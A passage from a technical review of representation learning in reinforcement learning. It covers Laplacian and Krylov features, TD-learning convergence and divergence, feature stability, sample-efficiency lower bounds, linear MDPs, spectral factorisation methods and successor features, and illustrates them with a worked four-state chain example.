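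With two eigenvectors on the chain, the approximate reward is (−0.18, 0.07, 0.43, 0.68), and the optimal values under it are 5.17, 5.94, 6.52 and 6.77. The largest error is 3.23, in state 4, where the true value is 10. The bound on this error is 7.07. Using the actual error in the reward, which is at most 0.43 in any state, tightens the bound to 4.27. Although the error in state 4 is large, an agent that optimised the approximate reward would still move right, which is the optimal policy for the true reward.

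This theorem concerns the error from replacing the reward with r̂, not the distance from V* to the span of the features. On the chain, V* = (7.29, 8.1, 9, 10) is within 0.14 of the span in every state, and the error of 3.23 comes entirely from changing the reward. If r̂ were the true reward, the theorem would give zero error because r̂ is in the span, even though the optimal values for r̂ are not. The theorem assumes an agent that can solve the problem for r̂ exactly, using a richer representation than k weights.

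The proof also weights all states equally when it uses the total squared error to bound the largest error. This works if the data-gathering policy visits every state equally often. Otherwise the eigenvectors are perpendicular only when states are weighted by how often they are visited, and the same step adds a factor to the bound that grows as the rarest state becomes rarer.

In a four-room grid with 104 states and four different rewards, Chandrasekar and Machado found that the bound always held and tightened as they added eigenvectors. Smoother rewards gave much smaller errors. But for one reward, the best policy for a five-eigenvector approximation never reached the goal. Their agent, the Laplacian Keyboard, addresses this by switching between several such policies.

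### Rewards the features miss

That failure is unsurprising when only one state gives a reward. Averaged over all possible goal states, k eigenvectors on n equally visited states capture exactly k/n of the reward's squared norm, so five eigenvectors on 104 states capture about 5% on average.

A reward can also be orthogonal to the kept features, as the chain's third eigenvector was to the two smoothest ones. The fourth eigenvector, (−0.27, 0.65, −0.65, 0.27), is orthogonal to them too, and with this reward the agent does worse as a result. Always moving right is again the best policy and is worth 2.71 from state 4. But the random walk's value function has no component on the two kept features, so the best fit is zero in every state and gives the agent no reason to prefer either direction.

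The main objection to Laplacian features is that their order depends only on the transitions. *An Analysis of Laplacian Methods for Value Function Approximation in MDPs* (Petrik, 2007) proposed choosing eigenvectors by their coefficients in V^π, which also depend on the reward, instead of by the resolvent weight alone. However, standard solvers cannot find the eigenvectors in that order.

### When the policy changes

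Giorgi and colleagues' bound is for features and values that come from the same policy. An agent that is improving its policy usually has features from an earlier policy, and the bound does not cover that case. On the chain, the bound also does not apply to the best policy, because the theorem, like Chung's Laplacian, requires a policy that keeps returning to every state.

There is still a reason to expect V* to be smooth on the old graph. Suppose moves are deterministic and reversible and rewards lie between 0 and 1. From a state s′ the agent can step to its neighbour s, so V*(s′) is at least γV*(s). Neighbouring values therefore differ by at most 1 − γ times the larger one, and so by at most 1, even though V* can be as large as 1/(1 − γ). The argument fails at a ledge that the agent can fall off but not climb, since the state below may be worth almost nothing.

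Data from a better policy does not necessarily give better features. The agent that steps right with probability 0.8 is closer to optimal than the random walk, but the constant vector and the agent's second eigenvector fit V* with a total squared error of 0.35, compared with 0.03 when the second eigenvector comes from the random walk (weighting states equally in both cases). The agent's eigenvector is nearly flat between states 3 and 4, where V* is still rising.

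### Building the basis from the reward

Petrik instead started from the reward. Since V^π = r + γP^π r + γ²(P^π)² r + …, the vectors r, P^π r, (P^π)² r and so on are natural features, and their span is a Krylov space. The first n of them are always enough to represent V^π exactly, even if P^π lacks a full set of eigenvectors. Because Krylov vectors describe the near future well and smooth eigenvectors are better for the distant future, he also tried putting a few eigenvectors before the Krylov vectors.

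The two approaches fail in opposite ways on the chain. The table gives the total squared error over the four states in fitting the random walk's V^π with γ = 0.9.

| Features | Reward in state 4 | Reward equal to fourth eigenvector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 smoothest eigenvectors | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| 3 smoothest eigenvectors | 0.027 | 0.37 |
| r, P^π r | 5.85 | 0 |
| r, P^π r, (P^π)² r | 2.35 | 0 |
| 2 smoothest eigenvectors and r | 0.009 | 0 |

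When the reward is in state 4, r is nonzero only there and P^π r extends only one state further, so any combination of these two Krylov vectors is zero in states 1 and 2. This would be a serious limitation in a large maze with one goal. Adding r as a feature alongside the two eigenvectors works better than adding a third eigenvector.

Petrik compared the methods on a grid of two 10 by 10 rooms joined by a doorway. He used a smooth reward, a reward perpendicular to the top 40 eigenvectors and a reward perpendicular to the top 190. The reward perpendicular to the top 190 was the easiest for every method except the Laplacian one. With the smooth reward and γ = 0.99, eigenvectors beat plain Krylov vectors for the first 10 features, after which the Krylov methods did much better. Computing 50 Krylov vectors took 0.24 seconds, compared with 2.99 seconds for 50 eigenvectors. But a smooth reward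 is spread over many states, so these tests did not include the case where Krylov vectors do worst. They also assumed a known transition matrix, a fixed policy and few enough states to list.

Parr, Painter-Wakefield and colleagues, in *Analyzing Feature Generation for Value-Function Approximation*, also from 2007, add features one at a time. Each new feature is the Bellman error of the current estimate, r + γP^π Φw − Φw. On the chain with the reward in state 4, the agent starts with no features, so its first error is r. The TD solution with this one feature has weight 1.82, which leaves an error of (0, 0, 0.82, 0). This becomes the second feature, and the next error is (0, 0.58, 0, 0). Every new feature is perpendicular to the earlier ones, as Parr and colleagues prove in general, and each tightens the bound on the approximation error. *Incremental Basis Construction from Temporal Difference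 Error* notes that with enough of these features, any value function can be represented exactly. On the chain, the features move back from the goal one state at a time, as the Krylov vectors do.

An agent without a model has to estimate each Bellman error from samples and train a function to predict it in unseen states, which can be as hard as learning the value function directly. Both kinds of feature are also specific to one reward and one policy. If the goal moves, the agent must rebuild them, but it can keep its Laplacian eigenvectors.

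### The default representation

A more recent proposal puts the reward inside the matrix before taking eigenvectors. The default representation comes from work in neuroscience by Piray and Daw, and Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, developed it for reinforcement learning. Here the agent has a default policy, often a random walk, and pays a penalty for departing from it. There is no discounting, and every reward before the end of an episode is negative. The representation is

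Z = [diag(exp(−r/τ)) − P]^-1,

where P is the default policy's transition matrix and τ sets the size of the penalty. An entry of the resolvent adds up all paths from one state to another, weighting each by its probability and by γ for every step. Z also adds up paths, but replaces the powers of γ with exp(total reward on the path/τ), so unpleasant paths count for little.

If every state has the same negative reward c, then Z is a multiple of the resolvent with discount factor exp(c/τ) and has the same eigenvectors. Otherwise the eigenvectors differ. Suppose the reward in the chain is −3 in state 2 and −1 in every other state, and τ = 4. The top eigenvector of the resolvent is constant, but that of Z is (0.34, 0.26, 0.55, 0.72). It is lowest at state 2 and highest in states 3 and 4, where the agent can avoid state 2.

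Tse and colleagues tested this on four grid worlds where each step gave a reward of −1, certain tiles gave −20, and the shortest route to the goal crossed those tiles. They gave a learning agent a small extra reward for moving to states where the top eigenvector was larger. With the eigenvector of Z, the agent learned to go around the low-reward tiles. It did significantly better than with the resolvent's eigenvector, which led it straight through them. Without low-reward tiles, the two performed about the same. The agent received the eigenvectors in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent could learn them in time to benefit.

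They also used the size of Z's rows, while the agent was still learning them, as an exploration bonus. On RiverSwim, a standard exploration problem, the average return was 2.96 million with this bonus, 1.21 million with a bonus based on the successor representation, and 25,000 with no bonus. On a second problem, SixArms, the confidence intervals were too wide to tell which of the two bonuses did better.

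Taking costs into account makes the representation less flexible. Once the agent has Z, it can compute optimal values for any new rewards at terminal states with a linear formula, but the formula gives exp(V*/τ) instead of V* and holds only for the problem with the penalty. If a reward changes anywhere else, Z changes too. The exponentials also cause numerical problems. With the τ of 1.3 from the reward experiments, a tile with a cost of 20 puts exp(20/1.3), about 4.8 million, on the diagonal. Tse and colleagues suggest the successor representation may be the better choice for environments with uniform step costs.

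Tse and Machado (2026), in *DROGO*, train a neural network to output the logarithm of Z's top eigenvector directly, without computing Z. Their objective makes the connection to the Laplacian plain. Among vectors u of a fixed length, the top eigenvector minimises

uᵀ(I − P)u + sum over s of exp(−r(s)/τ) u(s)²,

with P symmetrised. The first term is the Laplacian's quadratic form, and the second pushes u towards zero wherever the reward is very low. As τ grows, the second term becomes the same for all states and the Laplacian eigenvectors return. So τ controls how much the features depend on the reward, but a large τ costs the agent the detours and a small one makes the eigenvector's entries so tiny that, without the logarithm, a slight error by the network can turn them negative.

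## Is it enough that the features can express the value function?

The errors in the last two sections measured how far a value function lies from the span of the features. An agent also has to find the right weights from experience, and it can fail even when the span contains a good estimate. TD learning may converge to a poor estimate or diverge, and an algorithm that finds good weights may need more data than any agent could collect.

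### Where TD learning settles

Averaged over the data, the TD update from the first section is w ← w + α(b − Aw), with

A = ΦᵀD(I − γP^π)Φ and b = ΦᵀDr.

D is a diagonal matrix that holds the fraction of the data coming from each state. The TD fixed point is the w that solves Aw = b, which makes the average update zero. It satisfies Φw = Π(r + γP^πΦw), where Π is the projection onto the span of the features. At the fixed point, a Bellman backup usually moves the estimate out of the span, and the projection brings it back to where it started.

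The TD fixed point can differ from the projection of V^π. In the random walk on the chain, with the reward vector (0, 0, 0, 1) as the only feature, the projection gives state 4 its true value of 3.97, but the TD fixed point gives it only the 1.82 found in the last section. The TD value is lower because half the agent's steps from state 4 lead to state 3, where the estimate is always zero. With the constant and the position as features, the TD fixed point is (1.28, 2.09, 2.91, 3.72), only about 0.01 from the projection in every state.

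Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that TD learning with fixed linear features converges if the data are on-policy, meaning that they come from the policy the agent is evaluating. The policy must keep returning to every state, no feature may be a combination of the others, and the step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate. The argument measures distances with each state weighted by how often the policy visits it:

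1. Averaging a function over next states cannot increase its weighted length, so a Bellman backup brings any two estimates closer by at least a factor of γ.
2. Projection in the same weighting never moves two functions further apart.
3. A backup followed by a projection therefore also shrinks distances by γ. It has exactly one fixed point, and the average TD update always moves the weights towards it.

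The same argument shows that the error at the fixed point is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the error of the best fit, or 10 times when γ = 0.9. Applying Pythagoras' theorem to the parts of the error inside and outside the span lowers the factor to 1/√(1 − γ²), or 2.3. In the example with the reward as the only feature, the actual factor is 1.17. If V^π is in the span, the best fit has no error, so TD learning finds V^π exactly.

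### Divergence on the chain

Suppose the agent still moves at random but is learning the values of the policy that always moves right, which are 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10, so its data are now off-policy. It visits the four states equally often and learns from its steps to the right, with position (1, 2, 3 or 4) as its only feature. The best weight, 3.02, fits the values crudely but ranks the states correctly.

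TD learning does not find this weight. With weight w, the estimate at state 1 is w and the estimate at state 2 is 2w, so the target for state 1 is 1.8w. The update raises w to close the gap, but this moves the target up faster than the estimate. The same happens in states 2 and 3. Only state 4, which leads back to itself, pulls w down. Here A is a single number,

A = (−0.8 − 1.4 − 1.8 + 1.6)/4 = −0.6,

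and because it is negative, every update moves w further from the fixed point. Starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.1, the estimate for state 4 passes 2,000 after 100 average updates. The true value is 10.

TD learning can diverge even when the features fit the value function exactly. If we remove the reward, every value is zero and w = 0 represents them exactly, but A is unchanged, so any other starting weight still diverges. In *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning*, the journal version of their paper, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy prove that for any fixed sampling distribution over two or more states, there is a reward-free environment and a single feature for which TD learning diverges.

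Sutton and Barto's textbook calls the combination of bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data the "deadly triad". DQN has all three. Its data are off-policy because it learns from stored experience gathered by older versions of its policy. The convergence theorem also assumes a fixed policy and linear features. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy give a three-state example in which TD learning diverges even with on-policy data, because the approximator is nonlinear. They call the example somewhat contrived and leave open whether a neural network could behave this way.

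### The model inside TD learning

Parr, Li and colleagues (2008), in *An Analysis of Linear Models, Linear Value-Function Approximation, and Feature Selection*, explain what the fixed point represents. Suppose the agent uses its features to fit a small linear model of the environment by least squares. One matrix predicts the next features from the current ones, and a vector predicts the reward:

P_Φ = (ΦᵀΦ)^-1 ΦᵀP^πΦ and r_Φ = (ΦᵀΦ)^-1 Φᵀr.

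Solving the Bellman equation in this model gives w = (I − γP_Φ)^-1 r_Φ. Substituting the definitions of P_Φ and r_Φ gives the TD fixed point, so TD, a model-free method, and a linear model built on the same features give the same value function. This also holds when states are weighted unequally.

In the divergent example, the fitted model predicts that each step multiplies the position by 36/30 = 1.2, even past state 4, where the chain ends. After discounting, each predicted reward is 1.08 times the one before, so their sum is infinite. Solving Aw = b directly still gives w = −1.67, but the resulting values are negative even though the environment has no negative rewards.

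The model also shows where errors come from. Parr and colleagues split the Bellman error of the fixed point into two parts:

Bellman error = Δ_R + γΔ_Φ w.

Δ_R is the error in predicting the reward and Δ_Φ is the error in predicting the next features. For the random walk with the constant and the position as features, the reward part is (0.20, −0.10, −0.40, 0.30) and the feature part is mostly smaller, (0.04, −0.11, 0.11, −0.04). The current features predict the next ones well, and most of the error comes from fitting a straight line to a reward that occurs in one state. The two parts can also cancel. With V^π as the only feature, the reward and the next feature value are both predicted badly, but the Bellman error is zero.

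If P^π maps the span of the features into itself, the span is an invariant subspace and Δ_Φ is zero. The fixed point is then the exact value function for the fitted reward, so choosing features reduces to predicting the reward. Any set of eigenvectors of P^π spans an invariant subspace, which also explains why the smoothest eigenvectors fail when the reward is perpendicular to them. *Linear Feature Encoding for Reinforcement Learning*, by Song, Parr and colleagues, extends this theory from a fixed policy to choosing actions, and uses it to train an encoder that produces linear features from raw images.

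### Which spectral features are stable

In *Representations for Stable Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Ghosh and Bellemare (2020) call a set of features stable if, for some step size, TD learning converges to the fixed point from any starting weights. This holds exactly when every eigenvalue of A has a positive real part. A does not depend on the reward, so the reward affects the fixed point but not whether TD learning converges to it.

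The approximation error depends only on the span of the features, but stability also depends on the choice of features within that span. When the agent evaluates the always-right policy on the chain from random-walk data with the features 1 and position, the eigenvalues of A are −0.12 and −0.38, and TD learning diverges. If the agent measures position from the middle of the chain instead, as (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5), the features still represent the same straight lines. The eigenvalues are now 0.10 and 0.46, and TD learning converges to (6.76, 7.57, 8.38, 9.19), which is close to the true values. The fixed point is the same for both sets of features, so an agent that solved Aw = b directly would find it with either.

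For this reason, most of Ghosh and Bellemare's guarantees are for orthonormal features, which have unit length and are perpendicular to each other when states are weighted by how often they appear in the data.

| Features | Stable with off-policy data? |
|---|---|
| Schur vectors of P^π | Always |
| Orthonormal basis of the Krylov space | If the rewards at the first few steps nearly predict the next one |
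| Raw Krylov vectors r, P^π r, … | Not in general |
| Smoothest eigenvectors of the symmetrised Laplacian | Not in general |
| The same without the eigenvectors that grow too fast | Always, in any parametrisation |
| Top singular vectors of P^π or of the resolvent | Not in general |

Schur vectors extend eigenvectors to matrices that are not symmetric. The Schur decomposition writes P^π as URU^-1, where the columns of U are perpendicular and R is zero below its diagonal. The first k columns of U always span an invariant subspace, which means that P^π maps each vector in the subspace to another vector in it. Projecting the result onto the subspace therefore changes nothing, so the nonzero eigenvalues of the projected matrix are all eigenvalues of P^π, and none exceeds 1 in size. Singular vectors instead minimise the error of a low-rank approximation to P^π, and that approximation can have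 eigenvalues above 1/γ.

The "safe" Laplacian drops every eigenvector of the symmetrised transition matrix whose eigenvalue is 1/γ or more. This can remove much of the value function. For the always-right policy with random-walk data and γ = 0.9, the largest eigenvalue is 1.25, which is above the cutoff of 1.11, so its eigenvector is dropped. That eigenvector is proportional to (0.09, 0.24, 0.50, 1) and accounts for 74% of the squared norm of the value function.

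Ghosh and Bellemare tested the bases in a four-room grid, using data from a uniformly random policy to evaluate a near-optimal one. Singular vectors of the resolvent had low error but were unstable for most small numbers of features. The raw and orthonormal Krylov bases had the same approximation error but very different stability. The safe Laplacian lost accuracy by dropping its top eigenvectors and never regained it. Schur vectors were stable and accurate, but estimating them from samples took about ten times as much data as estimating singular vectors or Laplacian eigenvectors. The orthonormal Krylov basis did well on all of these measures, but it requires the reward. A neural network could learn the Schur and orthonormal Krylov bases by predicting its own next features or future rewards. The analysis covers a single policy with fixed features, whereas a deep agent changes both during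 training.

### When good features still need too much data

Stability is a property of a particular algorithm. We can also ask whether any algorithm could find a good policy from few samples when the features can represent the right values. Here "few" means polynomial in the number of features d and the episode length H.

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that features may not be enough for sample-efficient learning even if they approximate Q^π for every policy. Their lower bound applies when the worst-case approximation error is of the order of √(H/d). It holds for deterministic environments in which the agent knows the transitions but not the reward.

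The idea is easiest to see in a binary tree with one rewarding leaf. A d-dimensional space contains exponentially many unit vectors that are almost perpendicular to one another, so each leaf can have its own as its feature vector. If the weight vector equals the rewarding leaf's vector, the linear estimate is 1 at that leaf and within a small error of zero everywhere else. For H = 20 and an error of 0.1, about 2,000 features are enough, up to a constant factor. But the agent learns almost nothing about the other leaves by visiting a wrong one, so it may have to search a million of them.

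If the features represent Q^π exactly for every policy, an agent with a simulator that lets it try any action in any state needs only polynomially many samples. If the features have a small error ε, the agent can still efficiently find a policy within order √d·ε of the best, but getting within order ε can take exponentially many samples. Data that cover the states a good policy visits also make learning feasible, because the difficulty in these examples is finding those states.

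Representing only Q* is a weaker condition. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, showed that it is not enough, even when the representation is exact and the agent has a simulator. Any planner that reliably finds good actions needs exponentially many queries in d or in H, whichever gives the smaller number. In their environments, every state has a huge number of actions with nearly perpendicular features. The gap in value between the best action and the others is exponentially small at the end of the episode, where the only random rewards are, and grows towards the start.

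If the rewards were deterministic too, the problem would be easy, because Wen and Van Roy had shown that an agent in a fully deterministic environment with linear Q* acts suboptimally in at most d episodes. These results all concern worst cases, and typical environments may be easier. But Du and colleagues argue that their construction is not unusual, because almost any feature extractor admits a hard instance of this kind.

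### Completeness and linear MDPs

A stronger condition is that the features can represent the result of a Bellman update. The optimal Bellman operator T acts on any action-value function Q by

TQ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × expected value of max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

A feature set is Bellman complete if TQ lies in the span whenever Q does. The inherent Bellman error is the largest error, over all Q in the span, that remains after fitting TQ as well as possible, and it is zero for complete features. With a fixed policy, completeness means that the reward is in the span and the span is invariant, so both of Parr and colleagues' errors are zero. Adding a feature never makes a value function harder to express, but it can destroy completeness. On the chain without rewards, the constant alone is complete for the random walk, but the constant and the position together are not, because the expected next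 position stops being linear in the current position at the ends of the chain.

Linear MDPs guarantee completeness. In a linear MDP there are d features φ(s, a), a vector μ(s′) for each next state and a vector θ such that

P(s′|s, a) = φ(s, a)·μ(s′) and r(s, a) = φ(s, a)·θ.

Substituting these into the Bellman equation for any policy gives

Q^π(s, a) = φ(s, a)·[θ + γ × sum over s′ of μ(s′)V^π(s′)].

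The bracket does not depend on s or a, so Q^π is linear in φ for every policy. The same argument works with any function in place of V^π, so the features are complete. A transition matrix that factorises like this for a small d is called low-rank.

The chain is a linear MDP with five features. Four indicate the next state and the fifth is the reward. Under the best policy, the weights on the first four are 0.9 times the state values, and the weight on the reward is 1. Five features are not many fewer than the eight state-action pairs. In any deterministic environment, the rank of the transition matrix equals the number of states that some action can reach. An exact factorisation of a deterministic video game's transition matrix would therefore need about as many features as there are screens.

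The table sums up the worst-case results for exact representation.

| What the features represent exactly | Can polynomially many samples suffice? |
|---|---|
| Q* | No, even with a simulator, unless transitions and rewards are deterministic |
| Q^π for every policy | Yes, with a simulator |
| The Bellman update of every function in the span | Yes |
| Transitions and rewards (linear MDP) | Yes |

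### Learning a factorisation of the transitions

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the finite-rank restriction by letting φ and μ have infinitely many components. A singular value decomposition of the transition probabilities then gives a factorisation for any well-behaved environment. The features come from P(s′|s, a) rather than P^π, so, unlike Laplacian eigenvectors and successor features, they do not change when the policy does.

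An agent that doesn't know the transition matrix can learn its factors from sampled transitions. Speder, the simplest of the methods Gao and colleagues compare, trains networks φ and ν to make φ(s, a)·ν(s′) large for real transitions and close to zero for random pairings. Minimising its loss recovers the leading singular subspace of a rescaled transition matrix. Similar losses can factorise the successor measure, which describes long-run visits instead of single steps.

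The more flexible energy-based methods assume that P(s′|s, a) is proportional to exp(φ(s, a)·ν(s′)). This expression equals a Gaussian function of the distance between φ(s, a) and ν(s′), multiplied by one factor that depends only on φ(s, a) and another that depends only on ν(s′). The Gaussian is an inner product of two infinite-dimensional feature vectors, which sines and cosines of random projections can approximate. Among these methods, Diff-SR learns to remove noise from next states, and CTRL-SR learns to pick the true next state from a set of noisy candidates.

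Gao and colleagues tested four methods on 27 simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where the agent observes the positions and velocities of a body. All four used the actor-critic algorithm TD3 and trained for a million frames. They consistently beat TD3 alone, with the largest gains on the humanoid and dog bodies. The energy-based methods did best, and Speder, the method closest to a finite linear MDP, generally did worst. On eight tasks with camera images, Diff-SR and CTRL-SR matched or beat agents that learn a full model of the environment, and trained in much less time.

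These results support linearity less than they appear to. In theory, the features already express every Q^π, so the critic never needs to adjust them, but also training them with the critic's loss improved performance on every task that Gao and colleagues tried. They think the finite approximation discards components needed to represent the values. The best methods also let the critic tune the frequencies of the sines and cosines, so its estimate is not linear in a fixed set of features.

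### Training for completeness

*Spectral Bellman Method* (Nabati, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains features to be Bellman complete instead of factorising the transitions. Suppose we take many weight vectors, compute the Bellman update of each resulting Q-function and make the results the columns of a matrix. If the features are complete, this matrix is the product of Φ and a matrix of updated weights, so its rank is at most d. The method alternates between learning the two factors, much as power iteration finds singular vectors. It samples the weight vectors from a narrow distribution around the agent's current weights, so the features only need to be complete for the Q-functions the agent is likely to encounter next.

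The learned features also guide exploration. Before collecting data, the agent adds random noise to its output weights, with more noise in directions that its past features have rarely covered. This is called Thompson sampling. The table gives mean scores, where 1 is human performance, on 55 Atari games after 100 million steps and on nine games that need more exploration.

| Agent | All games | Exploration games |
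|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1.62 | 0.24 |
| DQN with the new features | 1.80 | 0.33 |
| DQN with the new features and Thompson sampling | 2.23 | 0.45 |
| R2D2, a stronger recurrent agent | 3.21 | 0.40 |
| R2D2 with the new features | 3.30 | 0.45 |
| R2D2 with the new features and Thompson sampling | 3.53 | 0.61 |

Over all games, most of the gain comes from combining the features with the exploration method. The features alone add 0.18 to DQN's score, and the two scores have reported margins of 0.12 and 0.13. Thompson sampling with ordinary DQN features reaches only 1.73, so the exploration method needs suitable features. Fitting the Bellman updates by plain squared error gives a score of 1.82. Nabati and colleagues report that the width of the weight distribution needs careful tuning, and that the method does worse than DQN in precision games such as Breakout.

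### Separate factors for states and actions

The methods that factorise transitions usually feed the state and the action into one network. Wu and Li (2026), in *Factorized Spectral Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, split them, so that

P(s′|s, a) = sum over k of f_k(s) g_k(a) m_k(s′).

Each component pairs a pattern in the state with a pattern in the next state, and the action only scales the connection between them. This suits a walking body if the same few movements recur under many actions. Their agent, FaStR, is trained like CTRL-SR and differs only in having separate state and action networks. The table gives mean scores over eight runs, where the maximum score is 1,000. The TD-MPC2 agent plans with a learned model.

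| Task (number of action dimensions) | CTRL-SR | FaStR | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run (6) | 898 | 899 | 933 |
| Quadruped run (12) | 910 | 941 | 919 |
| Humanoid stand (21) | 752 | 858 | 673 |
| Humanoid walk (21) | 394 | 591 | 589 |
| Dog stand (38) | 870 | 955 | 799 |
| Dog run (38) | 505 | 538 | 181 |

The advantage is largest on the humanoid and smaller on the running dog, where contact with the ground couples states and actions more tightly. On seven further tasks with at most five action dimensions, FaStR matched CTRL-SR on five and did worse on two. Wu and Li also prove that, if the environment has this factorised form, the number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy grows more slowly than for a joint network. But they compare upper bounds, which does not establish that the joint network needs more samples.

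Separate factors also allow partial retraining. When Wu and Li scrambled which action channels controlled which of the humanoid's joints, they froze the state network and retrained only the rest. On the walking task this agent scored 394, the same as CTRL-SR retrained from scratch but well below the 591 that FaStR scored before the change.

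## What do successor features add?

With fixed features, an agent has to learn new value weights every time the reward changes, because the weights combine the reward with where the agent is likely to go. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, separated the two. He described each state by the states that tend to follow it, reasoning that an agent should generalise between two states when their successors are similar.

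The successor representation of a state is its row in the resolvent M = (I − γP^π)^-1, which lists the expected discounted visits to each state from that starting state. For state 1 of the chain, the row is (3.97, 2.63, 1.87, 1.53). When the goal moves, the agent can multiply M by the new reward vector to get the new values of π without further learning.

The agent can learn M by TD without seeing a reward. After a step from s to s′, it updates every entry in row s:

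M(s, j) ← M(s, j) + α [1 if s = j, else 0, + γM(s′, j) − M(s, j)].

Column j of M is the value function for a reward of 1 in state j, so learning M is ordinary TD learning run on one reward per state. It has no advantage for a single task. *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (Blier, Tallec and Ollivier, 2021) proves that, in a table with deterministic rewards, learning M and multiplying by the rewards gives the same estimates as TD learning on the values. Learning M helps when the reward changes or arrives late, but it requires a table with n² entries instead of n.

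### From states to features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2017), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the n states with d features. Suppose the expected reward is linear in the features, r(s, a) = φ(s, a)·w. Then the weights come out of the discounted sum:

Q^π(s, a) = E[φ₀·w + γφ₁·w + γ²φ₂·w + …] = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]·w = ψ^π(s, a)·w,

where φ₀, φ₁, … are the features the agent meets when it starts with action a in state s and then follows π. The vector ψ^π(s, a) holds the successor features. It satisfies a Bellman equation with φ in place of the reward,

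ψ^π(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γE[ψ^π(s′, a′)],

so TD learning can estimate it. If φ has one indicator per state-action pair, ψ is the successor representation over pairs. Finding w for a new task is a regression of observed rewards on φ.

For state values the algebra is the same. With the constant and the position as φ on the chain, the random walk's successor feature for the constant is 10 in every state, and for the position it is (20.97, 23.40, 26.60, 29.03). If the reward in each state were the state's number, the successor feature for the position would be the value function. Its values don't lie on a straight line, so any linear estimate from φ is off by at least 0.19 in some state, but ψ represents them exactly. Successor features can therefore give exact values whenever the reward is linear in φ, while an ordinary linear estimate can do so only if the value function is linear in φ. When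 the reward isn't linear either, this advantage can disappear. For the usual reward of 1 in state 4, regression gives w = (−0.5, 0.3), and ψ·w = (1.29, 2.02, 2.98, 3.71) is about as far from the true values as the best straight line.

### Reusing old policies

The successor features ψ^π belong to one policy. After the reward changes, ψ^π·w gives the value of carrying on as before, which is rarely what the agent wants. Barreto and colleagues addressed this with generalised policy improvement. The agent stores successor features for several policies π₁, …, πₙ, computes the value of each under the new w, and acts by

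π(s) = argmax over a of max over i of Q^πᵢ(s, a).

With exact values, this policy does at least as well as every stored policy from every state. The proof extends Bellman's policy improvement theorem:

1. Let Q_max(s, a) be the largest of the stored values Q^πᵢ(s, a).
2. Suppose the agent takes action a, and then collects Q_max at the next state with the new policy's action. Since the new policy picks the action that maximises Q_max, this is worth at least r + γE[Q^πᵢ(s′, πᵢ(s′))], which equals Q^πᵢ(s, a), for every i.
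3. So a Bellman backup under the new policy never lowers Q_max. Repeated backups keep raising it or leave it alone, and they converge to Q^π, which is therefore at least Q_max.

If the stored values have errors of up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ), or 20ε on the chain.

The new policy can be much better than any of the old ones. Suppose the agent has stored "always left" and "always right", and the reward moves to state 2. Each old policy passes through state 2 once and earns 1 from there. The new policy steps right from state 1 and left from states 3 and 4, so it keeps returning to state 2. It earns 5.26 from state 2, which is the best possible.

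A second theorem bounds the loss compared with the optimal policy by 2/(1 − γ) times (φ_max × the distance from w to the nearest stored task's weights + ε), where φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector. In the example above the bound is 28, although the actual loss is zero and no policy on the chain can earn more than 10. The bound is more useful as a reason to store policies for varied tasks than as a prediction of the loss. Barreto and colleagues also note that the method adds nothing to ordinary training on one task, where the latest policy is already better than the earlier ones.

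Their first experiment used four rooms containing 12 objects of three classes. The agent had to collect good objects, avoid bad ones and reach a goal. The value of each class changed every 20,000 steps, which made 250 tasks. With successor features, the average return was more than double that of a method that reuses old policies without them, and that method's return was roughly double Q-learning's. Agents that learned φ from the first 20 tasks reached good performance sooner than an agent given features that predicted the rewards perfectly, possibly because the learned features were active almost everywhere and gave a denser signal.

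In the second experiment, a simulated two-joint arm trained to reach four of 12 targets, and its returns rose for the other eight too. But the features were the negated distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had supplied the test rewards in advance. The experiment tested whether policies for four targets help with the others.

### One network for many policies

Storing a separate ψ for each policy limits the agent to combinations of what it has stored. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, trained one network ψ(s, a, z) for a whole family of policies, where z is the weight vector of a task and stands for the policy that is optimal for it. The value of that policy on another task w is

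Q(s, a, w, z) = ψ(s, a, z)·w.

For a new task w, the agent can set z = w and rely on the network to generalise, use generalised policy improvement to take the maximum action value over the training tasks, or include w in that maximum. Setting z = w works if similar tasks have similar successor features. Taking the maximum over the training tasks doesn't depend on that, but it requires a training task whose policy also does well on w.

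Neither route guarantees a good policy. In *Distributional Successor Features Enable Zero-Shot Policy Optimization*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out that training on random z may not cover the policies that a new task needs. They instead model the whole range of successor features that follow each state in a dataset. For a new w, the agent picks the outcome with the largest ψ·w, and a second model supplies an action that leads there. The agent no longer depends on a chosen policy, but it is limited to outcomes that the data can support.

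### Continuous states

In a continuous space, an agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, so it would never observe the reward for reaching a given state. Blier and colleagues therefore use the successor measure, which assigns to each region of the state space the expected discounted number of visits to that region when starting from s. The measure of the whole space is 1/(1 − γ), the same as the sum of a row of M, and integrating the reward against the measure gives V^π(s).

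A network m(s, s₂) represents the measure as a density relative to ρ, the distribution of states in the agent's data:

V^π(s) = r(s) + average over s₂ from ρ of m(s, s₂) r(s₂).

The starting state has its own term because the visit at time zero is a point mass, which no smooth density can represent. On the chain, with all states equally common in the data, m(1, 4) is 1.53 divided by 1/4, or 6.1.

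To train m, the agent takes a stored transition from s to s′ and an unrelated stored state s₂, and changes the parameters in the direction

γ ∂m(s, s′) + ∂m(s, s₂) [γm(s′, s₂) − m(s, s₂)],

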